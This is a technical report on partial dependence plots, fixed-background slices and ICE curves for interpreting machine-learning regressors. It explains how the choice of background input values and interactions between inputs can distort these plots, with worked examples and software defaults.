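# Partial dependence and two-variable response plots for machine-learning regressors: how the other inputs are set, and how that distorts the picture

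## What these plots show and the ideas they rest on

Partial dependence plots and two-variable response plots show how a machine-learning model's prediction changes with one or two of its inputs. Analysts draw them mainly for models that can't be understood by reading a short equation, such as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Many of these models are regressors, which are fitted models that predict a number from several inputs, such as the price of a house from its floor area, number of bedrooms, age and location. A regressor's prediction function, f, needs a value for every input and returns one number.

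Suppose the house-price regressor has ten inputs. A plot can put two of them, such as floor area and bedrooms, on its axes and show the predicted price as colour or contour lines. These two are the plotted inputs, and the predicted price as a function of both is the response surface. Milborrow (2026), in *Plotting regression surfaces with plotmo*, the guide to a plotting package for the statistical language R, calls the other eight background variables; this report calls them background inputs. To predict a price, f needs a value for each of them, so either someone chooses the values or the software fills in defaults unnoticed. Milborrow sees no perfect way to set them, because a flat picture of a model with many inputs always leaves out a great deal of information.

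### Additive functions and interactions

How much the background values matter depends on f. Suppose a toy regressor predicts price in thousands of dollars as f = 2 × area + 10 × bedrooms, with area in square metres. Going from 50 to 200 square metres adds 300 to the prediction whether the house has one bedroom or five. The number of bedrooms moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. If the function is instead f = 2 × area + 0.1 × area × bedrooms, the same increase in area adds 315 with one bedroom and 375 with five.

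The changed function contains an interaction, which means the effect of one input on the prediction depends on the value of another. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), by Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu, defines two numeric inputs x₁ and x₂ as interacting if the average of (∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂)² over the data distribution is above zero. If they do not interact, f is the sum of two functions, one that does not depend on x₁ and one that does not depend on x₂. If x₁ interacts with no other input, f is additive in x₁ and can be written as g(x₁) + h(all other inputs).

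If a model is additive between the plotted pair and the other inputs, it has the form f = g(x₁, x₂) + h, where h depends only on the other inputs. The two-variable plot then shows the same surface, apart from a constant, whatever values the other inputs are set to, even if x₁ and x₂ interact strongly. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001), which introduced partial dependence plots, also covers the product g × h, where those values only stretch or shrink the vertical scale.

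A plot can mislead when a plotted input interacts with a background input. *Partial Dependence Plots*, in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, plots predicted house prices against the age of the house and the average number of occupants per household. Age makes a large difference to the prediction below two occupants and almost none above two. A plot with both inputs on its axes shows this interaction, but the shape of a curve for age alone depends on how the software set occupancy. The curve is nearly flat if occupancy is fixed at three, steep if it is fixed at one and a half, and somewhere in between if the software averages over occupancy. Interactions among three inputs cause the same problem for two-variable plots, because the surface changes shape with the third input.

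An interaction in this sense is a property of the fitted function. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a very accurate regressor can contain strong interactions that are absent from the process that produced the data. They explain that when two inputs are highly correlated, the model can use a combination of them to approximate a curved effect of one.

### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

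How far a plot can mislead also depends on which input values occur together in the data. This table shows made-up counts for 100 houses.

| | 1 bedroom | 3 bedrooms | 5 bedrooms | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m² | 28 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 m² | 10 | 28 | 2 | 40 |
| 200 m² | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 38 | 40 | 22 | 100 |

The nine inner cells, divided by 100, give the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of floor area and bedrooms occurs. The bottom row gives the marginal distribution of bedrooms (38%, 40% and 22%), which ignores floor area. The row for one floor area, divided by its total, gives the conditional distribution of bedrooms at that floor area. Among the thirty houses of 50 square metres, for example, 93% have one bedroom, 7% have three and none has five.

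Here the conditional distribution changes from row to row, so knowing the area helps you predict the number of bedrooms. Inputs like these are called dependent. If they were independent, every row would show the same percentages as the bottom one.

Correlation is narrower than dependence. The usual coefficient, Pearson's, detects only straight-line relationships, so it can be zero even when one input completely determines the other. For example, if x₁ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and x₂ is its square, their correlation is zero. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, list confusing correlation with dependence among the common errors in reading such plots. They recommend adding at least one measure that detects curved relationships, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which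 compares the joint distribution with the one expected if the inputs were independent.

Two cells of the table are empty. Houses of 50 square metres are common and so are houses with five bedrooms, but no house in the data is both, and checking each input's range separately would not reveal this. The support is the region of input combinations where the data have a reasonable number of rows, and using f to predict outside it is extrapolation. The first toy regressor prices a five-bedroom house of 50 square metres at 150 with no warning. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, allows that a simple equation of the correct form may extrapolate well, but sees no reason to expect this of a regression tree or another flexible model. With ten inputs the problem is harder to see, because a point can lie among the data on the two plotted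 axes and still be far outside the support once the eight background values are included.

### Three ways to set the background inputs

Almost every plot of this family follows one of three procedures.

- Fix them: every background input stays at one value, such as its median or most common category, which gives a slice through f at that anchor.
- Average over all rows: at each plotted value, the software computes a prediction with the background values of every row in the data and takes the mean, which is the partial dependence (PD).
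- Average over similar rows: only rows whose plotted input is close to the value on the axis contribute, as in conditional mean plots (M plots) and, in a more refined form, accumulated local effects (ALE).

Suppose floor area is the plotted input and the number of bedrooms is one of the other inputs. At 50 square metres, a slice at the median sets the number of bedrooms to three, which matches two in thirty houses of that size. PD uses the marginal distribution, so 22% of its weight goes to five-bedroom houses of 50 square metres, which do not exist. An average over similar rows uses the conditional distribution and gives these houses no weight.

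*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) says that understanding an input's effect requires averaging over the other inputs in some way. That is fair if the aim is one summary for the whole data set. A slice holds the other inputs fixed instead of averaging over them, so the reader at least knows exactly which case it describes.

The terms for these plots are used inconsistently. "Partial dependence" commonly covers slices as well as averages over all rows. Greenwell (2017), which describes the R package *pdp*, reports that Milborrow's package offers "a poor man's partial dependence plot"; *pdp* averages, while Milborrow's package fixes the background inputs by default. "Marginal plot" is also ambiguous. Apley uses it for the average over similar rows and notes that others use it for PD, including in a popular boosting package. The confusion matters little for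 additive functions, because a slice and a PD curve then have the same shape. With interactions they can differ a good deal, so from here on "slice" means fixed background inputs, and "partial dependence" or PD means the average over all rows.

### Three questions a plot may have to answer

Someone looking at a rising curve of price against floor area may be asking any of three questions. How does the fitted function change when this input changes and the others stay fixed? How do its predictions behave on combinations of inputs that actually occur? What would happen in the world if somebody changed the input?

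The answers can differ, as the additive toy regressor shows. Increasing the area from 50 to 200 square metres with bedrooms held fixed adds 300 to the prediction. But the average prediction for the 200-square-metre houses in the table is 332 higher than for the 50-square-metre houses, because the larger houses have 3.2 more bedrooms on average and the regressor adds 10 for each bedroom. Both figures are correct, but an owner can't use either alone to predict how an extension of 150 square metres would change the sale price. The change depends on whether the extension adds bedrooms, and the regressor can estimate it only if it has learned what buyers pay for rather than what tends to go with expensive houses.

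Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that no single way of setting the background inputs is right in general. They studied Shapley values, which divide one prediction among its inputs, but response plots involve the same choice of whether to account for dependence between inputs. In their first experiment, they fitted a model of loan default and let each applicant reset up to ten inputs to the average, starting with the highest ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster when the rankings were computed without accounting for dependence. In the second, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of those 40 genes with rankings that accounted for dependence.

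The loan experiment clearly addressed the question about the fitted function, because success meant a better score from the model, whether or not the applicants would have repaid. The gene experiment is harder to classify. Its aim was to learn about the world, and associations in the data gave better leads, but a list of genes for further testing does not yet establish what happens when a gene is switched off.

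Whether extrapolation is a fault also depends on the question. Molnar and colleagues point out that it can mislead analysts who want to know how a model treats realistic data, but can be exactly right for testing the model's sensitivity outside that data. They ask analysts to state their goal before choosing a method, and observe that many still do not.

A plot can also describe the fitted function f perfectly and still be a poor guide to reality because the regressor is poor. In a simulation with a known curved relationship, Molnar and colleagues drew PD curves for three regressors. The linear model gave straight lines, an overfitted random forest gave jagged ones, and only the model with low error on both training and new data came close to the true curve. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a plot shows causal effects, either. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) separates an input's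 direct effect from its total effect, which also includes effects that pass through other inputs. It gives an example in which a random forest's curve rises although the direct effect in the true model falls.

### Where the plots came from and who relies on them

Friedman's 2001 paper is best known for gradient boosting, which builds a regressor by adding up many small decision trees. The regressor predicts well, but nobody can understand hundreds of trees by reading them, so Friedman proposed the plots as a way to interpret it or any other black-box model. The paper already gives formulas for all three treatments of the background inputs. Friedman preferred averaging over all rows, arguing that an average over similar rows mixes the effect of the plotted inputs with effects that come only from their association with the background inputs.

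One of the paper's examples is a regressor that predicts the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from eleven inputs, ten of them concentrations of other chemicals. In the two-variable plot of gallium and zirconium, predicted titanium hardly changes with either element when the other is at its lowest, but changes increasingly as the other rises. This is the same kind of interaction that the multiplied term produced in the toy function. Friedman wrote that a set of such plots seldom describes a model completely, though it often gives useful clues.

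The plots have since spread beyond statistics. Engineers use them on surrogate models, which are fast regressors that stand in for slow computer simulations. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes PD as most appropriate when the inputs are independent. Engineers can often meet this condition because they choose the simulation runs, but analysts of hospital records cannot. For clinical research, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend PD plots for showing how changing one variable affects predicted risk across patients. They warn separately that such explanations describe associations the model has learned and do not establish causes.

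The plots have a more formal role in insurance regulation. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organization of state insurance regulators, has published guidance for officials who review tree-based models used to price car and home insurance. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) calls for at least one plot for every variable in the model and lists PD, ALE and Shapley plots as suitable. It places the plots at level 1, the information a reviewer needs to begin. The insurer should also give a rational explanation of each relationship, although "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". *Non-GLM Model Documentation* (Kloese, Yu and Perez, 2024), an NAIC staff presentation, summarizes the appendix for regulators.

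The guidance calls for plots of the relationship between each variable and the target, meaning actual claims or costs, but a PD plot shows the relationship between the variable and the model's prediction. The guidance also cautions that PD calculations assume each variable is independent of the others, yet it places the correlation matrix of the inputs at level 3, for cases where earlier answers have left concerns unresolved. It does so on the grounds that correlated inputs cause fewer problems for tree-based models than for older linear ones. That may be true of the model's fit, but it doesn't make the PD plot more reliable. A reviewer who follows the levels in order will read the PD curves before seeing any evidence on whether their main assumption holds.

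## Drawing a slice with the other inputs at median or most common values

A slice needs few predictions because it uses a single imaginary case. Suppose the house-price regressor has four inputs: floor area, number of bedrooms, age and location. To plot its predictions against floor area, an analyst follows four steps.

1. Choose a grid of floor areas, for example 50, 100, 150 and 200 square metres.
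2. Build one typical row from the median of each numeric input and the most common category of each categorical input. For the 100 houses in the earlier table, the median area is 100 square metres and the median number of bedrooms is three. If the median age is 30 years and the most common location is a suburb, the row is (100, 3, 30, suburb).
3. Copy the row once for each grid value and overwrite the floor area, which gives (50, 3, 30, suburb), (100, 3, 30, suburb) and so on.
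4. Compute f for every copy and join the results with a line.

For a heat map of area and bedrooms, the grid contains every combination of the two, the analyst overwrites both values, and colours or contour lines replace the curve. The values that stay the same are the anchor, a. For the curve the anchor is three bedrooms, 30 years and suburb, and for the heat map it is only 30 years and suburb. In symbols, the slice is

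slice(x_S) = f(x_S, a),

where x_S stands for the plotted input or inputs. The number of predictions equals the number of grid points, however large the data set is. A 20 by 20 heat map takes 400 predictions whether the training data have a thousand rows or a million.

### What the software does by default

Milborrow's R package, plotmo, draws slices by default. According to its help page, the default grid has 50 equally spaced values for one input and 20 by 20 for two, though 20 is sometimes too few for contour plots and heat maps. For a random forest, Milborrow lists the default plots as single curves for the ten most important inputs and surfaces for the six pairs among the top four. An interaction involving the fifth input therefore doesn't appear unless the analyst asks for that pair.

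Light-blue holes in some of these heat maps mark predictions outside the plot's vertical range, which plotmo sets without counting predictions far beyond the observed responses. A reviewer should ask about them, since they can indicate that the slice includes input combinations the data don't cover.

The plotmo package sets numeric background inputs to their medians. Until August 2018 it set categorical ones to their first category. Version 3.5.0 switched to the most common category because that seems more consistent with using medians, according to the package's change log, plotmo (2025). R orders categories alphabetically by default, so if the locations were city, country and suburb, the old rule treated every house as being in the city. The same code and model can therefore give different plots before and after the change. The current help page has the old rule in one entry and the new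 rule in another, but the change log and Milborrow's guide both confirm the new one.

Each time plotmo draws a plot, it prints a line with the anchor's values. Milborrow calls this line a reminder that the plot is just a slice. The line is worth saving with the figure because the curve alone doesn't show which house it describes.

*Balancing High Densities and Conservation Targets to Optimise Koala Management Strategies*, a study of where koalas live, draws each response curve over 100 values of one variable and holds all the others at their means rather than their medians. The exemplar() function, which Greenwell (2022) adds to the *pdp* package in *Approximate partial dependence plots*, reduces a data set to one row of medians and most frequent categories. For the Boston housing data, which cover 506 census tracts, that row has 16 columns, including 6.2085 rooms per dwelling, the median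 longitude and the median latitude. Because each median is taken separately, the resulting location may not be near any tract.

Greenwell built the function to save time. With 100 grid points and a random forest of 500 trees, the slice took 0.58 seconds and the full average took 1.98 seconds, and the two curves were nearly parallel. The fast version's name in the package is "approximate partial dependence plot", so a reader can't tell from the name alone whether the software averaged anything.

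### How much of the model a slice shows

Milborrow compares the plot to a slice of bread, which doesn't show the other end of the loaf. In one of the guide's figures, the curve for an input x₁ has a very different shape when x₂ is 15 than when x₂ is at its median of 72. The default plot shows only the curve at the median, and Milborrow warns that readers will be tempted to over-interpret it.

In another of the guide's examples, a slice at the median misses the most common shape of the response. Milborrow generated 5,000 rows with x₁ and x₂ spread evenly between 0 and 1. When x₂ is above 0.7, the response equals x₁ and so rises. When x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.7, the response is 1 − x₁ and falls. Below 0.4, it is 0.5 × sin(πx₁), a hump. A random forest trained on these rows and sliced at the median, x₂ = 0.5, gives a falling line. That shape is right for about 30% of the rows. The response rises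 for another 30%, and it rises and then falls for the remaining 40%.

A slice is exact up to a constant only when the plotted inputs do not interact with the other inputs. Without interactions, changing the fixed values of the other inputs shifts the prediction by the same amount at every grid point.

A quick check for interactions is therefore to draw the slice at two anchors and subtract one from the other. For the toy regressor f = 2 × area + 0.1 × area × bedrooms, predictions with three bedrooms exceed those with one bedroom by 10 at 50 square metres, 20 at 100 and 40 at 200, so area and bedrooms interact. With f = 2 × area + 10 × bedrooms, the difference is 20 everywhere. However, a constant difference between two anchors doesn't rule out an interaction. In the three-part example above, slices at x₂ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6 should look almost the same, and neither shows the rising line or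 the hump.

Milborrow nevertheless argues for slices because, although an averaged plot contains more information overall, it is easier in principle to understand what a slice leaves out. A slice at three bedrooms leaves out houses with any other number, and the analyst can look at those by moving the anchor. An average combines all the houses, and nobody can tell from the averaged curve which predictions rose and which fell. The argument is convincing for two or three background inputs, but with eight, the reader knows that nearly everything is missing and cannot judge whether it matters.

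### Medians that describe nothing real

Milborrow's argument also assumes that the anchor describes a possible case. Taking each median separately doesn't guarantee this.

Many regressors accept only numbers, so analysts convert a category into indicator columns, each with 1 for rows in one category and 0 for all other rows. Suppose 40% of the houses are in the city, 35% in suburbs and 25% in the country. Every column has more zeros than ones, so its median and most common value are both 0, and the anchor is a house in none of the three locations. The newer plotmo rule avoids this only if the regressor receives location as a single categorical input.

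How much harm this does depends on f. If location only adds a fixed amount to the price, the curve is too high or too low but has the right shape. Suppose instead that a square metre adds 3 to the price in the city, 2 in a suburb and 1 in the country:

f = area × (3 × city + 2 × suburb + 1 × country).

When the other inputs are all set to zero, the bracketed term is zero, so the slice is a flat line at a price of zero, even though the predicted price rises with area in every real location.

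A tree-based model would not return zero, but its prediction would depend arbitrarily on which columns it splits on. A tree that splits first on city and then on suburb treats the anchor as a country house, while a tree that splits only on country groups it with city and suburban houses. A forest averages the predictions of such trees. Using means instead helps little, because they give (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), and a tree that splits halfway between 0 and 1 handles that row exactly like (0, 0, 0).

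Analysts often drop one indicator column because the others determine it. The all-zero row then represents the dropped category, which is real but may not be common. If the analyst dropped the country column, every slice describes a country house, even though the country has the fewest houses.

Numeric inputs that must sum to one cause similar trouble. Suppose a regressor predicts crop yield from rainfall and from the shares of sand, silt and clay in the soil. The data contain equal numbers of three soils:

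| | Sand | Silt | Clay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Soil B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Soil C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With the soil shares at their medians, a slice for rainfall would use a soil whose parts add up to 0.3. The mean shares do add up to one, but a soil with a third of each part resembles none of the three soils. If the plotted input is itself one of the shares, no fixed values for the other shares will work, because the total changes as the plotted share changes.

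### Anchoring at a real row

The most direct repair is to take the other inputs' values from an actual row. Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, use the medoid by default, which is the row with the smallest total distance to the others. They put numeric inputs on a common scale before measuring distance, and use a different distance measure when some inputs are categorical. Because the background values come from a single row, they are consistent with each other, so a house has one location and the shares in a soil add up to one. Changing the plotted inputs can still create a combination that never occurs.

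Finding the medoid requires comparing every row with every other, which takes about eight million distances for 4,000 rows. Hurley and colleagues' software uses no more than 4,000 rows by default. The medoid can also be less typical than its central position suggests. In their data on daily bicycle rentals, it is a working day in the summer of 2011 with good weather. The data also cover 2012, when people rented more bikes, but the default slice doesn't show that year. In the soil example, all three soils are equally central, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

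### Using several anchors

A slice at a single anchor, real or not, cannot reveal an interaction. Lek's profile method, from a 1996 paper on neural networks in ecology, draws several slices on the same axes. NeuralNetTools' *Sensitivity analysis using Lek's profile method* documents a version for R. By default, it draws six curves for each input, one each with the other inputs all at their minimum, 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, and maximum. With 100 points on each curve, this takes 600 predictions per input.

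If the curves are not parallel, the plotted input interacts with at least one background input, but you can't tell which one from the curves because all the background inputs move together. Moving them together also makes impossible rows more likely. In the soil example, the shares add up to 0.3 at the minimum and 2.4 at the maximum. The documentation warns of "unlikely scenarios" when inputs vary together.

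Studies also differ in the levels they use. *Cascaded neural networks improving fish species prediction accuracy* rescales its inputs to run from 0 to 1 and uses five evenly spaced levels over that range. These levels are fractions of each input's range and can be far from the matching percentiles. If most lakes in a data set are small and one is huge, the 0.5 level for lake area is an area larger than that of almost every lake.

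*An ecologically constrained procedure for sensitivity analysis of Artificial Neural Networks* excludes unlikely combinations of inputs from a related method, which changes the inputs and measures how the output responds. The paper suggests that the same restriction would suit Lek's profiles. With the restriction, a different set of variables appeared to influence the number of fish species. This shows that unrealistic combinations can change the conclusions, but the study had no way to validate the new set, so it doesn't show that the restricted method's conclusions are correct.

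NeuralNetTools can also keep the background values plausible by grouping rows with similar inputs into clusters and setting those values to each cluster's mean. This follows the data better than percentiles do, although a mean can still describe a house that is partly in the city and partly in a suburb. Hurley and colleagues also offer cluster medoids, which are real rows.

They tested how many rows lie near such anchors, using 2,000 rows and 15 numeric variables from house sales in Ames, Iowa. A row counted as near if all its background values were within one standard deviation of the anchor's. Across 30 anchors, slices had an average of 16 rows nearby when drawn through randomly chosen rows, 25 through cluster medoids, and 34 through cluster means. For simulated data with independent inputs, every method averaged fewer than two nearby rows.

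Clustering clearly helps with real data, but 34 rows are less than 2% of the data set, and only about a quarter of all rows were near any of the 30 slices. Adding background inputs inevitably leaves fewer rows near a slice, because each input is another way for a row to differ from the anchor. Anchors chosen without looking at the data do even worse, and Hurley and colleagues expect most slices through them to be empty.

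### Panels and interactive slices

A panel of slices changes one or two background inputs and keeps the rest fixed, which makes it easier to see what alters the surface. In plotmo, an analyst can draw one by setting the background values in a loop. Hurley and colleagues drew three heat maps of temperature and humidity for a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals, all for weekends with good weather and no holiday. In spring 2011, temperature mattered most and humidity hardly at all. In spring 2012, the predictions were higher, especially on warm days. In autumn 2012, they were higher again, and high humidity reduced them. The joint effect of temperature and humidity therefore depends on the time of year, which one heat map could not have shown. The same pattern appeared when Hurley and colleagues changed the weather, weekend and holiday settings.

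The panels need a common colour scale, or the reader won't see a general rise in predictions from one panel to the next. The larger problem is that three values for each of eight background inputs make 6,561 heat maps. A computer can draw them, at 400 predictions each, but nobody will read them all. The analyst has to choose which background inputs to vary, and the plots won't show interactions with the inputs that stay fixed.

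Interactive software lets the analyst move the anchor and watch the slice change. O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2016), in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, introduced the R package condvis for this purpose. Beside the slice it displays plots of the background inputs, and a click on one of them moves the anchor there. The slice also shows the data points whose background values are close to the anchor's. In condvis2, the later version by Hurley and colleagues, a point at distance d from the anchor has the similarity score

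s = max(0, 1 − d/σ),

where σ is a cut-off set by the user. Points fade as s falls and disappear when it reaches zero.

O'Connell and colleagues trained a regressor to predict how much air a child can blow out in one second from sex, age, height and whether the child smokes. With age set to 14 and height to 67 inches, the prediction is slightly lower for smokers, and the data include both smokers and non-smokers near that slice. With age set to 6 and height to 55 inches, the prediction for girls is higher for smokers, but there are no smokers near that slice because the data contain no six-year-olds who smoke. Without the data points on the plots, the two slices would look equally trustworthy.

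O'Connell and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 background inputs, and note that categorical inputs with more than four or five categories are awkward to handle. An analyst can explore up to about 30 inputs with condvis2. If there are more, Hurley and colleagues recommend exploring the important ones and keeping the rest hidden at fixed values. The distance d does not include the hidden inputs, so a point that looks close to the slice can still be very different from the case the curve describes.

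Interactive exploration is also hard to report. An analyst may look at fifty slices and print only the three most striking. When the user closes condvis2, it can return a table of every anchor visited. Attaching that table lets a reviewer redraw the slices the analyst left out.

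## Computing partial dependence by averaging over the data

Partial dependence (PD) replaces the slice's single case with an average over every row in the data. If S stands for the plotted inputs and C for the background inputs, the definition is

PD_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C.

Here x_S is a point on the axes, X_C is a random draw of all the background inputs together, and p is their marginal distribution. The same mix of background values therefore applies at every point of the plot. Nobody knows p exactly, so the software uses the n rows of the data instead:

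PD_S(x_S) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾),

where x_C⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the background values of row i. Greenwell sets out the calculation as a short loop, which for floor area runs as follows.

1. Take the same grid of floor areas as for the slice: 50, 100, 150 and 200 square metres.
2. Copy the whole data set and change the floor area to 50 in every row, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Compute f for every row of the copy and take the mean, which is the height of the curve at 50.
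4. Do the same for 100, 150 and 200, and join the four points.

For a heat map of area and bedrooms, step 2 overwrites both columns.

The 100 houses in the earlier table have a mean of 2.68 bedrooms, so for f = 2 × area + 0.1 × area × bedrooms, the PD curve goes from 113.4 at 50 square metres to 453.6 at 200. The slice at the median of three bedrooms goes from 115 to 460. The two nearly agree because the mean and the median are close.

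Each copied row keeps the background values of one real row, so those values occur together in the data. The overwritten value may not be realistic alongside them, in which case the average includes predictions that the model extrapolated.

### How far an average and a slice can differ

Suppose f = x₁ × x₂, and the data have four rows in which x₂ is 1, 1, 2 and 8. The table gives the predictions as x₁ goes from 1 to 3.

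| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 | x₁ = 3 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row with x₂ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row with x₂ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row with x₂ = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Row with x₂ = 8 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 8 |
| PD (mean of the rows) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Slice at the median, x₂ = 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

PD is twice as steep as the slice, and neither slope matches that of any single row. The difference comes mostly from the last row. Without it, the slopes would be 1.33 for PD and 1 for the slice.

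Both curves are correct, but they measure different effects. If x₁ rises by one in every row, the average prediction rises by 3, which is the figure an insurer would want for a portfolio's total. For a case in the middle of the data, the prediction rises by 1.5. Greenwell's *pdp* package also lets the analyst replace the mean in step 3 with a median or a trimmed mean. Here the median of the four predictions has a slope of 1.5, the same as the slice, but with several background inputs the median prediction can differ from the prediction at the medians.

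### ICE curves

Each of the four data rows in the table traces its own line. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named this line an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It keeps one row's background values and varies only the plotted input:

ICEᵢ(x_S) = f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾).

An ICE curve is therefore a slice with a real row as its anchor, and the PD curve is the average of all the ICE curves at each grid point. Drawing the ICE curves takes no extra predictions, because computing the average already produces all of them. Friedman had already suggested in 2001 drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen rows and comparing them with the average.

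ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes it hard to see whether their shapes differ. Centred ICE curves remove these differences in height. The analyst picks a reference value x*, usually the lowest or highest on the axis, and subtracts each curve's prediction at x* from the whole curve. All the curves then equal zero at x*, and the height of a curve at the other end is the total change in that row's prediction. If the plotted input has no interactions, the centred curves coincide. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, subtract each curve's own mean instead, which avoids forcing the curves together at one end.

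Derivative ICE curves show the slope of each ICE curve. If the plotted input doesn't interact with the others, they all form one line. Goldstein and colleagues smooth each ICE curve before estimating its slope, which matters for tree-based models because their raw curves consist of flat steps and sudden jumps. Below the derivative curves, they plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the input to show where the rows differ most.

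They applied all three versions to a random forest that predicts home values in the Boston data. The PD curve for the age of the homes is largely flat. The centred curves rise for some census tracts and fall for others, until they differ by as much as 14% of the observed range of home values. The derivative curves show that the tracts diverge above an age of about 60, since the slopes below that are close to zero for every tract.

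ICE curves show that an interaction exists but don't identify the other input. Colouring the curves by a suspected input can help. In the Boston example, predicted values tended to rise with age in tracts where homes have more rooms than the median, and to fall in the others. Herbinger and colleagues warn that these patterns become hard to see when the interactions are complex.

ICE plots also work for only one plotted input. The scikit-learn user guide's chapter *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* attributes this limit to human perception, since with two plotted inputs every row would have its own surface. A PD heat map can therefore hide the same disagreement between rows, and there is no equally simple way to display it.

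### When rising and falling curves cancel

Goldstein and colleagues built an example in which the average conceals almost everything. They generated 1,000 rows from

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ × 1(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise,

where 1(X₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 when X₃ is at least 0 and otherwise equals 0. The three inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Y therefore falls with X₂ at a slope of −5 when X₃ is negative and rises at a slope of +5 when it is not.

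They fitted boosted trees to these rows and plotted the predictions against X₂. The ICE curves form a cross, with one group rising and the other falling, but the PD curve is nearly flat. This is because X₃ is at least 0 in half of the cases, so the last term in the formula adds an average slope of 10 × ½ = 5, which cancels the slope of −5.

A slice, which fixes X₃ at its sample median, gives a third picture. With the true formula, its slope is +5 if the median is 0 or above and −5 if it is below. Either is equally likely, so a new sample of 1,000 rows could reverse the slope. A slice through the fitted trees may have a slope between these two values. Goldstein and colleagues found that the fitted model switches from one slope to the other mainly where X₃ is between −0.025 and 0.025, and the median of 1,000 X₃ values is typically within about 0.03 of zero.

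Of the other two PD curves, the one for X₃ is flat because X₂ averages zero, and the one for X₁ has a slope of 0.2. X₂ can change the prediction by 10 and X₁ by only 0.4, but a reader with only these three curves would conclude that the prediction hardly changes and that X₁ matters most.

Goldstein and colleagues call the conclusion that X₂ is unrelated to the prediction "plainly wrong". The average is right, but a flat average doesn't mean that X₂ has no effect. The cancellation doesn't depend on the type of regressor. Herbinger and colleagues fitted a neural network to 500 rows from a similar formula and also got a nearly horizontal PD curve.

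A PD surface for X₂ and X₃ together would show the full interaction, because X₁ only adds a constant to it. Friedman therefore advises putting inputs with strong, complicated interactions in the same plot. But the analyst has to know which inputs those are, and the three flat curves don't show this.

The same thing can happen with real data. Goldstein and colleagues modelled depression scores for 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PD for treatment was flat, but switching from therapy to the drug changed individual patients' predicted scores by −3 to +3 points. Lower scores are better, and a 3-point change is clinically significant. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

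With 156 patients and 37 background inputs, the curves might cross only because the model has fitted noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore devised a visual test. They fit a model with no interaction between the plotted input and the rest, shuffle its errors to create artificial responses, and refit the original type of model to these. Any crossing in the resulting ICE plot cannot come from a real interaction. They repeat this 19 times and hide the real plot among the artificial ones. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is significant at the 5% level.

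The real plot for the depression data was easy to identify. In a second example, on how acidity affects the ratings of 5,000 white wines, the real plot was easy to confuse with an artificial one, even though the ICE curves had looked very different from each other.

### What partial dependence recovers exactly

PD recovers the shape of a function exactly in two cases. If f = g(x_S) + h(x_C), then

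PD_S(x_S) = (1/n) Σᵢ [g(x_S) + h(x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)] = g(x_S) + mean of h,

so the plot shows g up to a constant. If f = g(x_S) × h(x_C), then

PD_S(x_S) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(x_S) × h(x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) = g(x_S) × mean of h,

so it shows g up to a factor.

Neither line requires the inputs to be independent. For the additive toy regressor, PD therefore rises by 300, not 332, between 50 and 200 square metres. The 300 is the effect with bedrooms held fixed.

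The factor in the second case is the mean of h, which in the four-row example is the mean of x₂, or 3. If the mean of h is negative, the plot is upside down, and if it is zero, the plot is flat whatever the shape of g. This happens in the example of Goldstein and colleagues, where the formula, apart from the small X₁ term, is X₂ multiplied by a factor that is −5 or +5 and averages zero. A PD plot of a multiplicative function is safe to read only if h keeps the same sign, as when f predicts a price and h is a positive multiplier for location.

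A fitted regressor f is seldom exactly a sum or product of one function of the plotted inputs and another of the background inputs. Friedman checks how close it comes by computing the PD of the plotted inputs and the joint PD of all the background inputs, then seeing how closely their sum or product tracks f over the training rows. The closer the match, the more completely the plot describes the effect of the plotted inputs.

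### Choosing the grid

The software computes the average at each grid point and fills the gaps with straight lines or blocks of colour. Using every value in the data as a grid point is usually wasteful. In the Boston data, the average number of rooms takes 446 different values, and Greenwell notes that far fewer points give very reasonable results.

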